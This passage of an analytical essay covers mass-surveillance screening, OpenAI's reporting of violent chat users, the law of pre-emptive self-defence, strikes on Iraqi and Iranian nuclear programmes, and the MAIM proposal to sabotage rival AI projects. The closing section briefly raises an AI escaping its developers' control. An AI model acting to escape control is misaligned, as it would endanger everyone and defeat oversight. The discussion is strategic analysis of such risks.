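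Even at that ratio, the country would imprison about 6,000 innocent people and have a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 60 plotters (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). To have a 99 per cent chance of catching them all, the program would need a 99.98 per cent chance of detecting each one. New plots could begin at any time, so the government would have to keep screening. If it screened everybody daily with the original error rate, and each day's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 31 per cent of innocent people at least once a year.

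These figures rule out arresting people because a program flagged them, but they are less of a problem if a flag only leads to a closer look. If officers spent ten hours on each case, 60,000 cases would take 600,000 hours, or about a year's work for 350 officers. If they cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and kept nearly all the plotters, about 600 innocent people would remain, or ten for each plotter. But the officers need evidence that the program did not use, because a chemist flagged for buying chemicals will still look suspicious to an officer who checks only the receipts.

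Bostrom also suggests the milder response of keeping people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment. A false alarm could then end somebody's career, which is serious but far better than prison. If only certain scientists could carry out an attack, the government can leave everybody else alone. With 100,000 such scientists, the original program would wrongly flag about 100.

Nobody knows how accurate such a program would be. Its designers would need to test it on many known plotters to measure its detection rate, and there have been very few.

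### A sensor on everybody

Bostrom also considers a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software reviews the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them. Software and human supervisors also monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system.

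Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 per cent of output adjusted for price differences between countries, but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. The difference hardly matters, because the $140 is an assumption about future prices. Bostrom expects that at this price the savings on ordinary policing, courts and prisons would more than cover the cost.

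A tag might raise fewer false alarms than a program that studies purchases, because it records people's actions directly. It would work best against a weapon whose assembly looks like no other activity. It would be much less useful in a biology laboratory where even visiting experts cannot prove what the equipment is for, as happened at the Soviet Biopreparat sites.

Few people would agree to wear a tag today, but waiting until a danger appeared might leave too little time to build the system. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This could shorten the lead time enough, but an unused system would have an unknown error rate, and the police would discover its faults during an emergency. Regular use would reveal the faults sooner, but then the system would no longer be on standby.

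Bostrom accepts that keeping a surveillance system on standby is also dangerous. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and available to anyone who later wanted to misuse them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism".

### Abuse and lasting tyranny

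Officials have abused much weaker systems. In the 1960s the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. Bostrom adds that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and that people who feel they are always being recorded may stop saying anything unconventional.

Governments also tend to keep emergency powers. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people. It kept renewing or replacing the law for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent one in 2000. Expiry dates do sometimes end such powers. In March 2020 the US Congress let a surveillance power known as Section 215 lapse, more than 18 years after creating it.

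The worst outcome would be a tyranny that never ends, which the economist Bryan Caplan examines in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argues that past totalitarian regimes weakened when a leader died and less committed successors took over, and when people could see that freer countries were doing better. Better surveillance would help rulers find disloyal successors, and under a world government there would be no freer country for comparison. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one. Even a guessed probability belongs in the decision rule, because a tyranny of that length would be a disaster comparable to the one that surveillance is meant to prevent.

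Bostrom's main reply is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also suggests having 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised recording, which the authorities would receive only if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating.

These safeguards would make it much harder for one corrupt officer to spy on a neighbour, but they would do less to stop a government that controlled all the independent bodies or changed the law. Each additional consent required also makes it more likely that a threat will be missed.

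Bostrom's second reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible if a frightened government would be content with the system it already had, but it might instead strip out the safeguards. Bostrom also concedes that even a well-run system could inspire others to build versions without safeguards. He thinks some added risk of tyranny might still be worth accepting. Whether it is depends heavily on how likely someone is to invent a weapon so easy to make that milder measures would not stop it.

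The case for early policing also depends on how many people want mass destruction. Sceptics doubt that many do, because most violent people want to hurt particular enemies. Aum's attack in Matsumoto targeted judges, and its attack in Tokyo was meant to disrupt a police investigation. But Takahashi and colleagues report that members also testified to spraying anthrax in the hope of starting a world war.

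Airline pilots offer a rough check on Bostrom's figure of one in a million, because each of them has the means to kill a planeload of people. Of about 300,000 pilots, at least two deliberately crashed airliners in the 2010s, in Namibia in 2013 and in the French Alps in 2015. That is about one pilot in 1.5 million each year, so Bostrom's figure is not absurd, although wanting to destroy civilisation is far more extreme than killing 150 people.

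If the true figure is one in 100 million, the country in the screening example probably has no plotter, yet its program would still flag 60,000 people. There would be about 80 plotters worldwide. A low figure greatly weakens the case for one country to screen everybody, but it would not be very reassuring if a single person could start a catastrophe.

### Warnings from AI companies

AI companies already scan conversations for signs of violence. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. Some wanted to tell the police, but OpenAI banned the account without reporting it. In February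 2026 she killed eight people and then herself.

OpenAI's rule was to report only "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company argued that reporting people too readily would invade their privacy, and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing. The rule in effect required tactical warning, but there may have been no imminent plan to find eight months before the shooting.

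The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she had a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company discovered this account only after her name became public. A company that bans someone without telling the police may lose sight of that person while the police remain unaware of the danger.

A report from OpenAI to the police might not have prevented the shooting. The police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*. But learning about her conversations could have given the police a reason to reassess the danger she posed.

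O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting users several months earlier. It can now report a user who has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts on mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that the company would have reported the account it banned in June under the new rules. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed but got no answer, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could have reviewed old bans under the new criteria before the shooting.

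The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who return. The Logic reported that ministers had threatened to impose changes by law if the company did not act quickly. Several lawsuits followed, some alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled advice to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia is also suing (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

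OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users. A program that mistakenly reported 0.1 per cent of users would refer at least 200,000 innocent people to the police. Human reviewers are therefore essential, and looser criteria give them more borderline cases to judge.

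Some critics would rather not expand reporting to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) wants companies to be more open about their safety policies instead. The human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned that AI companies could become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People who fear a police visit may also stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have steered them towards help. These are good reasons to keep the threshold for calling the police high, but they don't rule out reporting the most alarming cases.

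Outsiders cannot yet judge whether OpenAI has set the threshold well. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. Regular reports are due from early 2027. It would help if they included how many cases reviewers considered but did not refer, and what the police found when they followed up the referrals. The reports will not cover people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, because no company sees those conversations.

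## Using force against a state before it threatens to attack

A government that suspects another state's laboratories cannot ask a court for a warrant to search them, as Japanese police could with Aum's compound. If the other state refuses to admit inspectors, the government must accept the uncertainty, persuade the UN Security Council to act, or use force without the Council's approval. International law allows the last option only in self-defence, so the legal argument is about how early self-defence can begin.

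### From the *Caroline* to the UN Charter

In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River at night and set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamer carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, later US Secretary of State, told Britain to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also wanted proof that the local authorities had done nothing unreasonable or excessive, according to the excerpt in the Squire Law Library's *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017).

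Hardly any government could pass Webster's test if it took the words literally, because a cabinet that has met to discuss a strike has had a "moment for deliberation". Oakley (2020) thinks lawyers have misread Webster, and that the main question is whether force is necessary, with the closeness of the attack as one consideration. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* takes the same view. This reading suits dangers that build up slowly, but it is hard to reconcile with Webster's word "instant".

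The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they act in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read strictly, this means a state must wait until it is attacked before defending itself with force. The UN panel of 2004 read it less strictly, accepting that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it, and the response is proportionate.

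Reactions to two Israeli attacks roughly follow that line. Many observers thought Israel's attack in 1967 was justified, when its Arab neighbours had mobilised and imposed a blockade, according to *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005). But the Security Council strongly condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States voted for the resolution.

In September 2002 the White House published a new National Security Strategy that argued for using force earlier. Its chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* noted that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces as a sign of imminent attack. It said that terrorists and rogue states would give no such sign, because they could hide their weapons and use them without warning. The United States would therefore act against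 a grave enough threat "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* observed that this stretched the word "preemption" to cover preventive war.

The strategy claimed a right to act despite uncertainty about when and where an attack would come. It said much less about uncertainty over whether an attack would come at all, and that uncertainty turned out to be the problem with the Iraq estimate issued the following month.

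The 2004 panel told states with such worries to take them to the Security Council. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, Washington had hoped the panel would broaden the right of self-defence and feared it would narrow it, but the panel did neither. It gave the Council much wider discretion than individual states, including the power to authorise force against a threat that is still distant. Before authorising force, the Council was asked to consider how serious the threat is, whether the purpose is proper, whether force is a last resort and proportionate, and whether acting would do more harm than holding back.

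The panel also wanted credible evidence of both capability and "specific intent". This is a sensible safeguard against another war like the one in Iraq, but it would rule out action against a state that had built a catastrophic weapon but not yet decided what to do with it.

### Does "imminent" mean soon, or the last chance to act?

Daniel Bethlehem's *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (2012) gives governments a list of factors for judging whether an attack is imminent. Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at Britain's Foreign Office, was writing about armed groups such as al-Qaeda. The factors include how immediate and probable the attack is, how much damage it would do, whether it belongs to a continuing campaign, and whether the state is likely to get another opportunity to defend itself effectively with less harm to bystanders. Under these principles,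 a state need not know exactly where the attack will happen, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. The American and British governments later adopted similar wording.

Considering whether a state will have later opportunities to act changes what "imminent" means. Suppose a state learns that its rival will attack in a year, and that next week the rival will move its missiles into tunnels no bomb can reach. If "imminent" means "soon", the state must wait, and by the time it can legally act, it will be unable to destroy the missiles. It can strike this week if the word instead means "the last chance to act".

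The second meaning seems obviously right in this example only because the attack is certain. Suppose instead that the rival has a 2 per cent chance of ever attacking. The tunnels will still be out of reach next week, so this is still the last chance to act, although there is probably nothing to prevent. In the decision rule, a closing window lowers *q*, the chance of preventing the disaster later, but doesn't change *p*, the chance that the threat is real. In the earlier example, a war with a 1 per cent risk of causing a comparable disaster was justified only if *p* was at least 2.5 per cent, so this state should not attack.

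A government that relies on the last-chance reading therefore still needs separate evidence that an attack is coming. Without that requirement, the test would permit far too many strikes, because almost every dangerous capability has a last convenient moment for destroying it, such as before a reactor is fuelled or before a rival's AI data centre opens.

Critics objected that Bethlehem's principles replace the practice of all states with the opinions of powerful ones. The objection has some force, because only a state with long-range aircraft or missiles can use a broad right to strike early. But a narrow reading of the right can also harm a state that sees a real attack coming, by forbidding it to act until it is too late. When an armed group has already attacked several times, those attacks provide much of the missing evidence of intent. A government that has never attacked anybody has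 no such record, so the principles are harder to apply to its laboratories.

### Why two well-informed states might still fight

The 2002 strategy assumed a reckless enemy, but a state may also attack a rising rival when neither side is reckless and both know all the facts. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why two states sometimes cannot settle a dispute without fighting, even though war is wasteful and leaves them less to share.

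One reason for using force this early is what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to stay moderate, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise, and no court can enforce it. The state will demand more once it is strong enough to do so.

Suppose two states dispute an oil field that yields 100 a year. The established state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but in a year the rising state will have a new weapon that cuts this to 40 per cent. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of the field's output, and the winner would keep the rest.

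If the established state fights now, it can expect 63 a year (70 per cent of 90). If it waits, the rising state could expect 54 a year from a war (60 per cent of 90) and will demand at least that much, leaving the established state at most 46. The established state therefore does better by attacking now. The rising state would not believe a threat to fight next year for more than 46, because fighting would then bring the established state only 36.

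Both states would prefer a permanent split of 65 to 35 to war, because the rising state can expect only 27 a year from fighting today. But the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep to that split, since in a year it could get 54 by breaking its promise. Even if it gave up the whole field this year, the established state would gain 37 over fighting, enough to offset only about two years of the 17 a year it would lose afterwards.

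Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Let *w* be the established state's chance of winning today, *s* the amount by which that chance is about to fall, and *k* the share of the prize that war destroys. Counting the whole prize as 1, a state that cares mostly about the long run compares two yearly payoffs:

- Fighting now brings *w*(1 − *k*).
- Waiting brings 1 − (1 − *w* + *s*)(1 − *k*), which is whatever remains after the rising state takes what it could win by force.

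Fighting brings more when

*s*(1 − *k*) > *k*.

For the established state to fight, the coming shift in power has to exceed the cost of war. The chance of winning today, *w*, drops out, so only the change matters. In the example, *s* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.1, so the left side is 0.27, which is more than *k*, and the state fights. If war would destroy 30 per cent of the field's output, *k* would be 0.3 and the left side would be 0.21, so the state would keep the peace. The break-even point is a loss of about 23 per cent.

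The shift also has to be fast. If the same change took thirty years, the rising state would have much longer to compensate the established one before gaining the advantage. A new weapon can shift the balance in one step, whereas economic growth seldom does.

In Fearon's account, the established state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. This explains preventive war but doesn't justify it, because no state may lawfully attack a neighbour to keep a better deal, such as a bigger share of an oil field. Bostrom's case for overriding sovereignty requires a danger to everyone, which a shift in power between two states does not by itself create.

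As an account of past wars, the argument explains the decision to risk war better than the decision to fight. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk a war. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he doubts that the fear alone caused the war.

Fearon also notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of what is making it stronger. Iran did something like this under the 2015 nuclear agreement, when it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, limited further enrichment and accepted closer inspection. Shipping uranium abroad is much harder to reverse than a promise. But the agreement also depended on the United States, the stronger side, which withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

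The model assumes that war settles the matter permanently, but an air raid on a nuclear plant may only delay the shift in power. If so, the attacker will face the same choice again in a few years.

### Waiting until a weapon seems close

Fearon and Powell assume that both states know when the shift will come. In practice, a government has to guess how far a rival's secret programme has progressed. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches such a programme through imperfect intelligence. Unless the two sides reach a deal, the state watching the programme waits until a weapon seems imminent, then attacks.

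Waiting makes sense because many programmes stall or end on their own. Suppose a war would cause 100 units of harm and a rival's bomb would cause 500. Each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the programme will collapse or its leader will give it up. A government could plan to wait a year and then attack if the programme is still running.

Attacking now is better than waiting only if the chance of a bomb within the year is above 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, waiting has an expected loss of 88, with 10 from the bomb and 78 from next year's war, which is less than the loss from attacking now. At 8 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 112, which is more than the loss from attacking now.

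The government never sees the true figure, only its analysts' estimate. If they say 8 per cent when the true figure is 2, it fights a war it would otherwise have avoided. If they make the opposite error, the bomb may arrive as a surprise. Bas and Coe call these outcomes "mistaken" preventive wars and surprise proliferation, and in their model both can happen without anyone acting foolishly.

In their earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) found that when only one side has a new weapon, war is more likely if the shift in power from the other side getting it would be large, probable and lasting. States have little reason to fight over a weapon that everyone will soon be able to counter.

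Bas and Coe have also modelled when a deal can replace fighting. They expect agreement either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to offer more, and the threat behind it is immediate war instead of sanctions. A government that expects a better offer later may refuse the early one and keep building. A reputation for making last-minute deals can therefore encourage the programmes those deals are meant to stop.

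Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* uses the 2016 model to warn that better intelligence or a stronger strike force can discourage one government from seeking a bomb but encourage another.

### When states have attacked nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps assembled the first broad dataset on such attacks. They looked for every occasion between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if its leaders authorised one that never took place, asked another country to cooperate in one, or argued for one in private. They then tested statistically which conditions made states more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

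States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if they had fought the other state before, if the two governments had very different foreign policy goals, or if the other state was highly autocratic. These conditions indicate how threatening a bomb would be in that state's hands, but they don't show that its leaders had decided to use one.

An introduction to Fuhrmann's chapter *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten strikes on nuclear programmes and notes that many of the programmes attacked were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. Many of the strikes came during ongoing wars. The Allies attacked a German-controlled heavy water plant in Norway, Iran bombed Osirak in 1980, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor later that decade, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. These attackers already faced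 most of the political consequences of fighting. Leaders also considered peacetime attacks on programmes including those of the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and North Korea, but decided against them each time.

The statistics include both attacks and plans for attacks, and a minister's reasons for arguing for a raid may differ from a cabinet's reasons for approving one. Scholars also still disagree about what drives these decisions. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits their model and contradicts earlier studies.

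Kreps and Fuhrmann examined actual strikes in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). They found that some had delayed a nuclear programme, chiefly by destroying plants needed to make bomb material, but that success depended on conditions an attacker often cannot count on. Past results may also overstate how well strikes work in general, because governments tend to choose targets they can find and destroy. In 2007, for example, Israel destroyed a secret reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. The Syrian programme was unusually easy to stop because it depended on one building and on foreign skills.

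### What the Osirak raid did to Iraq's programme

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor outside Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Israel could not wait, because bombing a working reactor would spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq was still years from a bomb, but Israel was about to lose its last chance to destroy the reactor without that contamination.

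Supporters of preventive strikes long treated Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as proof that such strikes work. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and after the Gulf War Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, thanked the Israeli general who had planned the raid for making the American campaign easier.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged that account in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using new Iraqi sources, including accounts by nuclear scientists. She found that before the raid Iraq had no organised weapons programme, only research that might have led to one. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have monitored it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the regime released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. By a widely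 repeated estimate, the nuclear staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 over the following decade. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and other governments had missed most of the work.

Braut-Hegghammer calls the raid's effects mixed. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new programme wasted a lot of time and money, but she thinks the raid increased the danger in the long run.

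Captured Iraqi records and recordings lend some support to the contrary reading. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied them for *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), found that Hussein told colleagues before 1981 that a bomb would let Arab armies fight Israel without fear of its nuclear weapons. If he already wanted one, he might have started a secret programme anyway, and a working reactor and trained staff would have helped him. Iraqi scientists also had reasons to tell interviewers that their early work had been innocent.

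These findings conflict less than the two sides suggest. A leader can want a bomb for years without giving anybody the money or the orders to build one. Israel seems to have been right that Hussein wanted a bomb, but wrong if it expected the raid to change his mind. The raid probably turned his vague ambition into a firm order, and also made that order harder to carry out.

The value of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor depends on the events of the following decade. Nobody used the delay to bring Iraq's nuclear work under better control. Inspectors dismantled the secret programme only after 1991, because Hussein had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. If he had not invaded, Iraq might well have had a bomb by the mid-1990s, and historians would judge the raid much more harshly.

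### Iran in June 2025

By spring 2025, Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Estimates of how near it was to a bomb differed widely, partly because they measured different things. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could probably make enough weapons-grade uranium for one device in less than a week. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a weapon within months, or in under a year. American officials told CNN that Iran was up to three years from being able to build one and deliver it to a target.

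Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's government disagreed and said it had intelligence that Iranian scientists were making progress on parts of a weapon.

Much of the dispute is over which of these periods counts as warning time. People who favoured a strike focused on the week. They argued that once Iran had weapons-grade uranium, it could hide it almost anywhere, and no air force could be sure of finding it. Opponents focused on the years and on the lack of a decision to build a weapon. They thought there was time for the negotiations already under way, and that inspectors would notice if Iran moved its uranium.

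Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, which cites Reuters, the campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. President Trump said it had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. A leaked early American assessment estimated that the programme had been set back by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

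The attack also ended most inspections. On 12 June Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Mediafax reports that inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they never got there.

Israel told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. The United States told the Council that it was also defending Israel. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia, China and more than 20 Arab and Muslim states condemned the attack.

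Many international lawyers thought Israel's attack on Iran was illegal. Marko Milanovic argued in the blog EJIL: Talk! that even if "imminent" is read generously, there must be some sign that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon, and that a state without the weapon can hardly have decided to use it. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany suggested in Just Security that Israel and Iran were already at war. The two states had exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024, and Iran armed groups fighting Israel.

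If Israel and Iran were already at war when Israel struck, Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. This is the better of the available defences, because Iranian missiles had landed in Israel. But it makes the nuclear programme just another target in a continuing war, so it is little help in deciding whether a state may strike a rival that has never fired at it. It also leaves open whether the size of the operation was proportionate to exchanges of fire that had stopped months before.

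### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that Trump said one reason was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The new campaign also hit nuclear sites, according to Metro Vaartha's *ഇറാൻ ആണവപദ്ധതിയിൽ ആശങ്കയുമായി യുഎൻ*.

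The claim that June 2025 was the last chance to stop Iran is hard to reconcile with a second attack eight months later. If it had been the last chance, a second attack would have been either unnecessary because the first campaign had succeeded, or too late because it had failed. Supporters of the claim can reply that the first campaign kept the chance open by destroying plants that would otherwise have produced a bomb. That may be true, but then the campaign only delayed Iran, and the attackers would need to keep attacking or reach an agreement before the delay ran out.

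In August 2026, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* described Iran's key nuclear sites as badly damaged. By early December, no public evidence had emerged that Iran had built a weapon. But American intelligence had found no decision to build one, so it is hard to say how much the bombing did to prevent it.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the first attack, and Ynet reported that what remained might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, believed that a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan, but his inspectors have not been able to check. In a confidential report of 13 November, which The National describes, they could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to other uses. They had planned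 to visit a plant on 13 June 2025, but still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. The US government has offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists.

Iran also appears to be building a fortified site inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reports satellite analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington showing that work began in December 2025, before the second attack, and has gone unusually fast. The institute thinks the site may be for missiles or other weapons but cannot exclude a nuclear purpose. Such uncertainty is common with dual-use facilities, and here there are no inspectors to help resolve it.

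In terms of Bas and Coe's model, the attacks lowered the chance of Iran getting a bomb in any given year but made that chance much harder to estimate. A government that can no longer tell a 2 per cent chance from an 8 per cent chance will find it harder to avoid either a mistaken war or a surprise bomb. The evidence about Iran's intent is also dated, because the American judgement of 2025 rested partly on what Ali Khamenei had decided, and Mojtaba Khamenei has since replaced him as supreme leader.

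The Osirak raid suggests that a government may work harder on a bomb and hide the work better after an attack, but there is not yet confirmation that Iran is doing so. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that Iran was not considering leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although membership had not protected its facilities, according to Tiền Phong's *Thổ Nhĩ Kỳ cáo buộc Israel cản trở giải quyết bất đồng*. A government planning a secret bomb might say the same, so his statement is weak evidence either way. In Iraq, too, outsiders did not learn what the raid had led to until ten years later.

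The costs are easier to see. Trump had expected the war to last a few weeks, but in December it was still unresolved, the US Navy was blockading Iran, and the oil trade through the Strait of Hormuz was still disrupted, as Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* reports. Quiggin expected advocates of preventive war to underestimate *C* this badly.

In June 2026 Iran and the United States came close to the kind of late deal that Bas and Coe describe. Under a memorandum reported in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium at a minimum, and the United States would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them. The deal collapsed within weeks, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026).

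The commitment problem now affects both sides. Iran has again refused to send its uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*), so its opponents cannot be sure that it will not build a bomb. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Iran wants a guarantee against further attacks before it readmits inspectors, and that Russia and China support this demand. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, says that the country has been attacked three times during negotiations. The United States could sign such a guarantee, but a later president could withdraw it, as Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement.

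## Sabotaging or deterring a rival state's AI project

Some strategists think governments may soon have to decide whether to stop a rival from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, before anyone has seen what it does. The governments that bombed Iran, by contrast, knew what a nuclear weapon does. These strategists expect a state to act before the rival makes any threat, because the project could be dangerous whatever the rival intends.

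If the project succeeded, the rival state would have superhuman AI scientists that nobody else had. It might use them to develop weapons faster than other states could develop defences, and perhaps to disarm a nuclear rival without retaliation. It could promise not to, but the commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe. If the project went wrong, its developers might lose control of the AI, which would endanger their allies as well as their rivals.

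Either outcome could come quickly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. If each generation designed the next at machine speed, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close, perhaps before anyone showed hostile intent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

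In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation could deter such attempts. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

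The argument assumes that a large enough lead in AI would threaten other states' survival, that those states would see the threat coming, and that they could disrupt the leader's project. On the last point, Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily bury them. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and slow the project down.

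*Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating measures a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project and could move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. Each step would show the rival that worse might follow and give it a chance to stop. The paper recommends that governments discuss these steps beforehand, along with the kinds of AI development they would not tolerate, and add inspections over time.

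Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before anybody can use it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think some standard objections don't apply. They argue that the saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and that fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it could never prove who was responsible. But under MAIM a government has to judge how dangerous an unfinished project is, while a government threatening nuclear retaliation only has to recognise an attack.

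They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote in September 2025, before the second bombing campaign, and the comparison has since become less encouraging. The first campaign didn't resolve the dispute over the programme, and it ended most inspections. Sabotage might likewise make an AI project harder to monitor, and MAIM depends on monitoring.

### Can a rival tell when to act?

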